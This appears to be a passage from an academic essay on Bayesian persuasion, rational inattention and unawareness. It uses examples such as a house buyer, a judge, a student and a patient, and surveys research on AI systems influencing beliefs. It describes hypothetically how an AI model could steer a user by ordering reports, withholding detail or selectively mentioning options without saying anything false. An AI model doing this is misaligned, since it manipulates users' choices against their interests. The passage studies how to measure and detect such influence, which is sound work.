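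The counterfactual baseline does detect this influence. If she would otherwise have opened the road report, the assistant has raised her chance of buying from 70 to 100 percent and cost her $6,450 on average. Her beliefs also end up, on average, 0.84 away from what they would have been, 0.42 on each question. Measuring how far her beliefs moved from her prior on each question would show which one she learned about, but not whether the assistant's ordering was the reason.

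### Choosing how much to take in

Economists usually model limited attention as rational inattention, an approach that goes back to Christopher Sims. Processing information takes effort, so the receiver chooses what to learn about and how much by weighing that effort against the better decisions the information would allow.

If the two reports took similar effort, a rationally inattentive buyer would open the road report, whichever came first, because only that one could change her decision. The order could influence her only by making one report harder to reach or to read. In *Strategic Obfuscation* (Linhares and Monte, 2025), a firm uses this kind of influence by choosing how hard its product information is to process.

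When attention takes effort, a sender may also have to reveal more. The judge gains nothing from the investigation that is best for the prosecutor, so if reading the report took any effort, she would ignore it and acquit everyone. Suppose a correct verdict is worth 1 to her and the effort of reading a report lowers her payoff by 0.05. The prosecutor must then offer her at least five extra correct verdicts per 100 cases. He can still incriminate all 30 guilty defendants, but 25 innocent ones instead of 30. The conviction rate falls from 60 to 55 percent, and she reaches the right verdict in 75 cases instead of 70, though the effort of reading offsets her gain.

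Dall'Ara (2025), in *Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver*, finds the same pattern when the sender does not know how much the receiver stands to gain from acting. Under his assumptions, the sender reveals more when paying attention takes the receiver a little effort than when it takes none. In his model, people who are already nearly sure what to do gain least from a message, so they make the least effort to see it, and the sender mostly reaches the undecided.

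### Withholding detail to help someone

In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) study a sender who wants the receiver to decide well but ignores the effort it takes her. They prove that full information is always best if there is only one issue, such as whether a defendant is guilty or innocent. With several issues, the sender may do better by withholding some information so that the receiver attends to the rest.

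Their follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), gives the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam. Each statement in the exam is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student answers with any number from −1 to 1 and loses marks equal to his squared error. His attention cost is κ times the expected squared distance between his posterior and his prior, added up over the three states. He will bother to distinguish two messages only if

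(difference between his answers)² ≥ κ × (squared distance between his beliefs)

We can apply this condition to an exam with ten statements of each kind and a κ of 0.6. Suppose the teacher labels every statement correctly. Telling "true" from "uncertain" would change the student's answer by 1, so the left side is 1. The squared distance between the two beliefs is 2, so the right side is 1.2, and he doesn't make the effort to tell them apart. Instead he learns only enough to rule out one extreme answer. He sorts the statements into two groups of 15, one with the ten true statements and five uncertain ones, the other with the ten false statements and the remaining five uncertain ones. He answers 2/3 for the first group and −2/3 for the second, and his average squared error is 0.22.

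Suppose the teacher labels one true statement and one false statement as uncertain. The student knows she does this but not which statements she picked. The label "uncertain" now leaves him with some doubt, so his belief after it is closer to his belief after "true". The squared distance falls to 1.54 and the right side to 0.93, which is less than 1. He pays full attention, gets only the two mislabelled statements wrong, and has an average squared error of 0.07.

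The teacher's altered labels improve the student's marks, but he would still have preferred the correct ones, because they let him get by with less work. His error and attention cost add up to 0.36 with the correct labels and 0.40 with the altered ones.

Unlike in the earlier result, full disclosure also doesn't move the student furthest from his prior. His expected squared distance from it is 0.22 under full disclosure and 0.55 when the teacher withholds something, because the distance depends on what he absorbs.

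If attention is costlier still, Lipnowski and colleagues find that the teacher should exaggerate, presenting uncertain statements as leaning towards true or false.

### Senders with other interests

In *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, Bloedel and Segal (2019) model the effort of attention differently. Their receiver spends effort deciphering the sender's message, including any noise in it, while the student spends effort only on what he learns about the state. The receiver then decides whether to take an action, such as buying a product.

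When both sides want the same decisions, the sender does best with simple messages. Bloedel explains in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* that the sender gives a plain recommendation where the stakes are high and the right action is clear, and full detail in the middling cases. The receiver then concentrates on those cases, pays more attention overall and decides better.

An online retailer that wants only revenue will instead distract customers with detailed information, so that they buy poor products by mistake more often. The amount of information a sender provides is therefore a bad guide to his intentions. A page full of accurate specifications may serve a customer worse than a one-line recommendation from someone who shares her interests.

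The benefit of withholding information also depends on whether the receiver can vary her effort. Bloedel and Segal show that if she has a fixed amount of attention and shares the sender's interests, full disclosure is always best, because she can ignore whatever she doesn't need. By the same reasoning, an honest assistant can't help a rational house buyer by hiding one of the two reports. If the buyer instead opens whatever comes first, the assistant can help by putting the road report at the top.

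Competition can help an inattentive receiver too. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) finds that, for many parameter values, rival senders can end up providing as much information as she would choose to learn if she controlled what was available.

### Does the usual method still work?

Defenders of the standard model can treat inattention as another updating error. Someone who skims a report will seem to misread the evidence if we ignore the effort that careful reading takes. De Clippel and Zhang state that this apparent error can be written as a distortion function when the attention cost is posterior-separable, meaning it is an average of costs attached to each posterior she might reach. The sender could then find his best signal with the concave closure, as before. As an example, they cite the costs that Lipnowski and colleagues use.

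The student's behaviour does not quite fit this description, because a distortion function cannot depend on what else the signal might have revealed. When the teacher labels everything correctly, a student who meets an uncertain statement ends up leaning towards true or towards false. If she revealed only which statements were uncertain, he would ignore her and stay at his prior, because his best answer would be 0 with or without the label. His belief about an uncertain statement therefore differs between the two cases, even though the correct posterior is the same.

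A weaker defence does hold, because Lipnowski and colleagues prove that the sender loses nothing by considering only signals to which the receiver will pay full attention. He can therefore still search among Bayes-plausible distributions, as long as he excludes those she would not find worth her full attention. The *p*/*q* limit and the no-harm result also still hold, because an inattentive receiver only scrambles the signal.

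### Attention that nobody chose

Rational inattention assumes that the receiver knows roughly what she is leaving unread and how much effort reading it would take. But a bold headline or the top place in a list can draw her attention before she has considered any of this. Economists and psychologists call this salience.

The buyer who opens the first report is responding to salience. A modeller could explain her behaviour by assuming a cost of opening the second report, but that cost would have to exceed $6,450, the value of the information she passes up. If a modeller may assume any cost that fits, rational inattention can explain any choice of what to read.

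People may also fail to notice what they have missed. In *Selective Attention and Learning* (2014), Joshua Schwartzstein describes someone who attends only to facts she already believes are useful, then updates her beliefs without allowing for the facts she ignored. She can miss an important pattern indefinitely because she never takes in the data that would reveal it.

Experiments also cast doubt on the assumption that people choose their attention well. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2020), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally*, asked participants how much they would pay to make a task less demanding. Participants offered more when accuracy earned a higher reward, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had correctly understood how much effort attention took them. Experience and feedback did not necessarily correct this.

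### Evidence on AI systems

Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study algorithms that have all the information about a case but show a person only a few features. They compare a sophisticated reader, who considers why the algorithm chose those features, with a naive one, who does not.

The difference matters in the house example if the assistant reads both reports and uses their findings to decide which to put first. If only one report found a problem, the assistant puts that one first. Otherwise, it puts the damp report first. The table gives the average squared error that remains after she has read one report.

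| Order of the reports | Naive reader | Sophisticated reader |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| A problem first, if there is one | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The sophisticated reader learns from the order of the reports. If the road report comes first, for instance, she knows that the house has no damp. The naive reader leaves her probability for the unread question at 0.3. She still gets closer to the truth than with a fixed order, but she becomes too pessimistic. Her probabilities for the two problems add up to 0.81 on average, although such houses average 0.6 problems. Bayes plausibility fails even though both reports are accurate.

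Guo and Spiess prove that when features are independent and have yes-or-no values, showing the most surprising ones is best for naive readers. Rules designed for sophisticated readers can mislead naive ones badly, and the best such rule is often infeasible to compute. In a simulation with data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, an algorithm that chose up to ten features for each home did better than one that revealed all 43 features other than the price, because extra features sometimes misled the simulated naive reader. The simulation had no human participants, and the model assumes that the algorithm's designer shares the reader's interests.

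Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, study influence in the opposite direction, with an AI agent as the receiver. They used more than six million Etsy product listings and measured how many bits each listing's text contributed to predicting whether an AI agent would select the product. After ChatGPT's release, the average rose by 0.143 bits from 0.645, out of a possible 1. Human respondents' answers implied little or no change in how much the listings helped predict people's choices.

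The data are observational, so they can't show that ChatGPT caused the change or that sellers intended it. A higher score also doesn't mean that agents choose a product more often, because a listing also scores higher if it is easier to reject.

Neither study shows how the order or prominence of items in an AI summary or search answer affects what people read. An experiment could test this by randomly varying which of two reports is listed first. Suppose the house has both problems, and 80 percent of participants open the first report while the rest open the second. Participants shown the damp report first would average a belief of 0.86 in damp and 0.44 in the road, and the other group would average the reverse. The two averages add up to 1.30 in both groups, so researchers would find the effect only by comparing the groups on each question separately.

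## Can the model represent influence on which questions get asked?

A patient is choosing between two drugs. She gives drug A a probability of 0.6 of being her best option and drug B 0.4. She has never considered that no treatment might be best for her. An assistant could answer all her questions about the drugs accurately and still influence her choice by mentioning that third option or leaving it out.

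Bayesian persuasion can't easily describe influence on which questions get asked, because the modeller lists the possible states before the sender acts, and the receiver's prior covers only those states. The patient's list has two states, so she has no belief about the third option, and we have no prior from which to measure a change. Inattention is a different problem, since an inattentive reader already has the question in mind but fails to take in evidence about it.

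### Improbable, ruled out or never considered

A possibility that someone has never considered is easy to confuse with one she thinks very unlikely or one she has ruled out. The table shows how the three differ.

| How the patient regards "no treatment is best" | Her prior for it | Effect of merely mentioning it | Limit (*p*/*q*) on the chance of raising it to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable | 0.01 | None | 2% |
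| Ruled out | 0 | None | 0 |
| Never considered | None | Can change all her beliefs | Undefined |

The standard model covers only the first row, because it gives every state a positive prior. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, since zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. If a message could arise only in states the receiver has ruled out, the rule gives her no posterior, because computing one would require dividing by zero.

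### Evidence for something ruled out

*Hide or Surprise?* (Galperti, 2015) models a receiver who understands every state but is certain that some of them are impossible, as astronomers before Copernicus were certain that the Earth does not go round the Sun. If a message could have arisen in some state she considers possible, she keeps her prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. Otherwise she replaces her prior with one that allows for the message, and updates that instead.

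In Galperti's main example, a lawyer wants the largest possible award for a client, and a judge wants the award to match the damage. Out of 100 cases, the damage is nothing in 35, $1,000 in 40, $2,000 in 15 and $3,000 in 10. The judge thinks it is either nothing, with probability 0.7, or $2,000, with probability 0.3. If the evidence rules out both, she switches to the true frequencies. The lawyer does best with an investigation that can produce four reports:

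| Report | Cases that produce it, out of 100 | What the judge concludes | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 with no damage | No damage | $0 |
| 2 | 15 with no damage and 15 of $2,000 | Either is equally likely | $2,000 |
| 3 | 30 of $1,000 and, very rarely, one of $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 4 | 10 of $1,000 and 10 of $3,000 | Her theory was wrong, and either is equally likely | $3,000 |

The average award is about $1,800. It would be $1,600 if the lawyer never disproved the judge's theory and $1,500 if he disproved it whenever it was false. Report 3 works because the judge has ruled out the $1,000 cases, which produce almost all such reports, so she takes it as proof of $2,000. In 20 cases out of 100, report 4 raises her probability of $3,000 from zero to one half, although the limit calculated from her prior is zero.

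A receiver's certainty can also obstruct the sender. In another of Galperti's examples, the sender's payoff is 2 when the receiver rules out one of two states, but would be 2.875 if she thought both equally likely. He would like her to think so before he shows her any evidence, but no signal can persuade her to. Galperti suggests that changing her mind might take a different kind of persuasion, such as showing that her theory contradicts itself.

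Galperti considers whether the model could also describe a receiver who has never thought of the missing states. But a receiver who understands the signal has already heard every state described. If she ignores the new states until evidence forces her to accept them, hearing about them changed nothing. If she adopts a wider prior at once, the model becomes the standard one with a new starting point. Neither version explains how the description changed her beliefs.

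### Never having thought of it

Economists call the patient's condition unawareness. *Unawareness* (Schipper 2014) defines it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Being unaware of an event differs from assigning it a probability of zero, and the difference can appear in what people choose. An event is null for someone if what would happen in that event makes no difference to her choices. In a paper on expected utility, Schipper finds that a person is unaware of an event exactly when her choices treat both the event and its negation as null. If the patient had instead ruled out doing best with no treatment, the negation would not be null, because she would be certain of it and base her choices on it.

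Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed in 1998 that a model with a single list of states cannot represent unawareness. Schipper gives a short proof from four conditions:

- If the patient is unaware of a possibility, she doesn't know it, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- She never knows that she is unaware of that particular possibility.
- If she is unaware of a possibility, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.
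- She knows anything that is true in every state on the list.

Suppose she is unaware that no treatment might be best. Then she is also unaware of her unawareness, so she doesn't know that she doesn't know she is unaware. But by the second condition, it is true in every state that she doesn't know she is unaware, so by the fourth condition she does know this, which is a contradiction. Nobody in such a model can therefore be unaware of anything.

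*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) avoids the contradiction by using several lists of states, some more detailed than others. Each person reasons with the list that contains what she can conceive of. Schipper's survey illustrates this with the sale of a firm. The owner knows that a lawsuit might reduce the firm's value, and the buyer knows that an innovation might increase it, but neither has thought of the other's possibility. The full model has four states, but the buyer's list has only two, one with the innovation and one without.

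A similar model by the economist Jing Li starts from yes-or-no questions. A person's states are the possible combinations of answers to the questions she has in mind. The buyer has one question, so he has two states. We can then describe influence on which questions get asked as a change in a person's set of questions. A sender who adds a question doubles the number of states without answering anything.

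The philosopher Seth Yalcin also argues that belief is relative to a question, which determines the possibilities a person distinguishes. Jane Friedman argues that suspending judgement is itself an attitude towards a question, so someone who has never considered a question hasn't suspended judgement on it. On that view, we shouldn't fill in the patient's missing prior with a neutral value such as one half, because a patient who thinks it 50 percent likely that going without treatment is best has considered the question and may act on that belief.

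### What a mention does to her other beliefs

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for what happens when someone becomes aware of a new possibility. The ratios between the probabilities of the old states stay the same. If the new possibility gets probability *n*, then

new probability of an old state = (1 − *n*) × its old probability

Suppose the assistant raises the option of no treatment, and the patient gives it a probability of 0.5. Drug A falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and drug B from 0.4 to 0.2, so A is still 1.5 times as likely as B. The rule is Bayes' rule in reverse, because if she later learned only that one of the two drugs was best, updating would take her back to 0.6 and 0.4.

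The rule does not determine *n*, the quantity that matters most to a persuader. *Unawareness and strategic announcements in games with uncertainty* (Ozbay, 2007) studies a fully informed announcer who chooses which possibilities to mention to an unaware decision-maker. To predict the decision-maker's resulting beliefs, Ozbay has to add an equilibrium concept and a refinement that restrict what the decision-maker can believe about the newly mentioned possibilities.

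The usual protections fail when the assistant mentions a new drug. A Bayesian's belief in drug A could fall after one message only if it would have risen after another. The patient's belief in A falls from 0.6 to 0.3, although no answer she could imagine would have lowered her belief in both drugs she knew of. The mention can also leave her worse off on average. Suppose her original beliefs were accurate and the assistant, without saying anything false, mentions a drug C that is never best. If she gives C a probability of 0.5, she chooses it and is always wrong, whereas she would have been right 60 percent of the time with A.

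Once she has taken in the new option, her beliefs form an ordinary prior and the limits apply again. If she starts with a belief of 0.5 that going without treatment is best, a sender can raise that belief to 0.9 at most 56 percent of the time. He could not have influenced it before someone mentioned the option.

The measures of distance can't easily handle the mention of a new option. If we write her original belief as 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of her new belief from it is infinite, because it includes the logarithm of 0.5 divided by zero. It would also be infinite if she gave the new option a probability of only 0.001, and it would be zero if the assistant had stayed silent. So we can use the divergence to detect that a new option entered her beliefs, but not to measure how much it mattered. The squared shift is finite, at 0.38, but it also relies on a zero that she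 never assigned.

We can avoid the invented zero with Frankel and Kamenica's value of news, which compares her new choice with her old one using only her new beliefs. Suppose she cares only about choosing the best option. Her old choice, drug A, now has a 30 percent chance of being right, and her new choice, no treatment, has a 50 percent chance, so the mention is worth 0.2 to her. But mentioning the worthless drug C would get the same score. Detecting the harm requires the true frequencies, under which mentioning C leaves her worse off by 0.6.

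### Should the old ratios stay the same?

Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, object that learning of a possibility can itself be evidence. In their example, someone watches another person do puzzling things and concludes that the person is irrational. He then becomes aware of a fact he had not thought of and realises that he did not fully understand the situation, so he now thinks it more likely that the other person had a good reason.

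The patient could reason in the same way. Suppose her doctor recommended drug B and she thought he was being careless. The assistant then mentions that drugs can interact, a possibility she had never considered. She may now suspect that the doctor had a reason for his recommendation and come to prefer B, even though she has learned nothing about interactions in her own case. If she does, the ratio between A and B has changed, contrary to the rule.

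Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later generalised the rule so that a discovery can also eliminate some old states. That covers discoveries that refute an old belief, but the patient's case is harder, because the mention only changes how much she trusts her doctor.

### Enlarging the list of states

A defender of the standard model might reply that the modeller can include "no treatment is best" in the list of states from the start. An observer could then describe everything that happens to the patient, noting that she considers two states when the assistant is silent and three when it speaks, and compare the outcomes. This comparison again uses the counterfactual baseline, which works here without any prior for the new option.

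But the enlarged list does not give the patient a prior of her own. If the modeller sets her prior for the new option at zero, Bayes' rule can never raise it to 0.5. If he sets it at 0.5, mentioning the option changes nothing, and he can't explain why she was 60 percent confident in drug A beforehand. Schipper makes the related point that models in which one structure contains everyone's possibilities describe the situation from an outsider's view, because showing the structure to the buyer would make him aware of the lawsuit. Piermont argues that unawareness produces its own patterns in people's preferences, so treating it as uncertainty will fail however complicated the uncertainty is.

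The reply works better for a patient who suspects she may have missed something. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. Halpern and Piermont give such a person "shadow propositions", which stand in for whatever she suspects exists but cannot name. When she learns of a real possibility, she can replace a shadow proposition with something specific.

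Suppose the patient thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she has overlooked an option, and that such an option would have an even chance of being best. Her prior is then 0.54 for drug A, 0.36 for drug B and 0.10 for something else. When the assistant mentions the option of no treatment, she learns that she had overlooked one, and her probabilities become 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Her final beliefs are the same as before, but their divergence from her prior is now only 0.74 bits. If she expects the assistant to mention such an option exactly when one exists, she expects a mention 20 percent of the time, which is the limit that *p*/*q* allows.

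"Something else" therefore gives her only a crude baseline. If she also hadn't thought of surgery or physiotherapy, all three would share the same 0.10, so her prior wouldn't distinguish an assistant that chose to mention surgery from one that chose to mention the option of no treatment. And a patient who is sure she has thought of everything gives "something else" zero probability.

### When the receiver doesn't notice silence

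A patient who suspects she has missed an option, and trusts the assistant to mention it, concludes from the assistant's silence that there is no other option and moves her probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. An unaware patient draws no such conclusion, which gives a sender a reason to keep quiet.

Halpern and Piermont illustrate this with restaurant hygiene grades from A to F. If customers know about the grades, restaurants with an A display it, so customers infer that a restaurant without a sign has a B or worse. Restaurants with a B then display theirs to avoid being mistaken for a C or worse, and so on down the scale until only those with an F may stay silent. Economists have used this argument, known as unravelling, to claim that firms will disclose voluntarily and need no regulation. The argument fails if customers have never heard of the grades, because they then infer nothing from a missing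 sign. A restaurant with a B may also choose not to display its grade if its owner thinks customers would mistake it for the result of a pass-or-fail test.

Li and Schipper (2025), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, tested the argument in an experiment. A seller could disclose verifiable information about two aspects of a product's quality to a buyer. In one version the buyer knew both aspects existed, and in the other he was unaware of the second. As the theory predicts, information unravelled only when buyers knew about both. But Li and Schipper trace much of this result to sellers who naively revealed the second aspect and confused the buyers. The experiment therefore supports the prediction better than the explanation, which was that sellers would keep quiet for strategic reasons.

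Whether firms mention what customers have overlooked depends partly on the market. In *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory*, Filiz Ozbay considers an insurer who can mention risks that a customer has not foreseen. The insurer may offer a contract that leaves out some of these risks, but competition among equally well-informed insurers makes customers more aware. Li, Peitz and Zhao find that a monopolist is less likely to disclose information when more of its customers are unaware. The monopolist discloses more if it can target its messages precisely, because it can then inform the aware customers without alerting the rest. A chatbot that talks to each user separately could make such targeting easy.

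Experts may also give the least help to people who are least aware. *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Lei and Zhao, 2021) finds that a financial expert reveals every possible state to an investor who already knows of many, but only some or none to an investor who knows of few.

### Agendas and search terms

Political scientists studied this kind of influence long before the persuasion models. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that researchers who look only at who wins public decisions miss the power to keep an issue from coming up. Measuring the silent assistant's influence from the patient's prior has the same flaw, because her beliefs do not change.

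Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw found that, during the 1968 American presidential campaign, the issues undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, considered most important closely matched the issues the news media covered most. The match alone doesn't show whether the media influenced the voters or followed their interests. The voters had presumably already heard of most of these issues, so the study is more relevant to emphasis than to unawareness.

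People also choose questions for themselves when they search for information. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, with 9,906 participants, of how the wording of a search affects what people believe afterward. Participants tended to choose search terms that matched their existing beliefs. When they looked up a food or drink they were unsure about, the direction of the search term correlated at 0.34 with what they already thought. Only 8 percent said they had chosen their terms to confirm a belief.

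Leung and Urminsky then assigned search terms at random. On a seven-point scale, participants who searched Google for the health benefits of caffeine rated its effects at 5.06 on average, those who searched for its risks at 3.51, and those who searched for both at 4.43. In a similar study, 52 percent of students who searched for benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink over a decaffeinated one, compared with 36 percent of those who searched for risks. Answers from ChatGPT also shifted people's beliefs in the direction of the question, by about half a standard deviation on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, although the answers included the opposing view.

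In a follow-up, Leung and Urminsky separated the effect of the question from the effect of the evidence it produced. They told 251 people they were seeing the results for one of the three caffeine searches, but showed everyone the same results. Beliefs did not differ detectably according to which search people were told about. A Bayesian model would predict this for people who already know that caffeine might have both benefits and risks, since just mentioning a possibility they have in mind should not change their beliefs.

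Randomly assigned search terms resemble the queries and follow-up questions that search engines and chatbots suggest, because in both cases someone else chose the question. But participants had to use the assigned terms, while users can ignore suggestions. The experiments therefore show how much a question can matter once someone asks it, but they don't show how often a suggestion would lead someone to ask it.

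A second search did not weaken the link between participants' initial and final beliefs, but asking them beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search roughly halved the gap between the benefits and risks groups, from 1.67 points to 0.87. Leung and Urminsky also had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities, and randomly gave them either the most relevant answer to their question or one that covered several perspectives. The broader answers left people 0.58 points more positive about ageing, and participants found these answers just as useful. This is evidence that the breadth of an answer changes beliefs, but it does not show that the resulting beliefs were more accurate.

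These studies could use prior beliefs because participants already had the topic in mind. Researchers can't ask an unaware patient beforehand how likely it is that no treatment is best, because the question would make her aware of that option. They could instead randomly vary whether the assistant mentions the option, then ask everyone to list the options they are considering. If 10 percent list "no treatment" when the assistant doesn't mention it and 60 percent do when it does, the mention has raised the share considering it by 50 percentage points. A patient who had already thought of the option and dismissed it might leave it off her list, so researchers would also need to ask at the end whether it was new to her.
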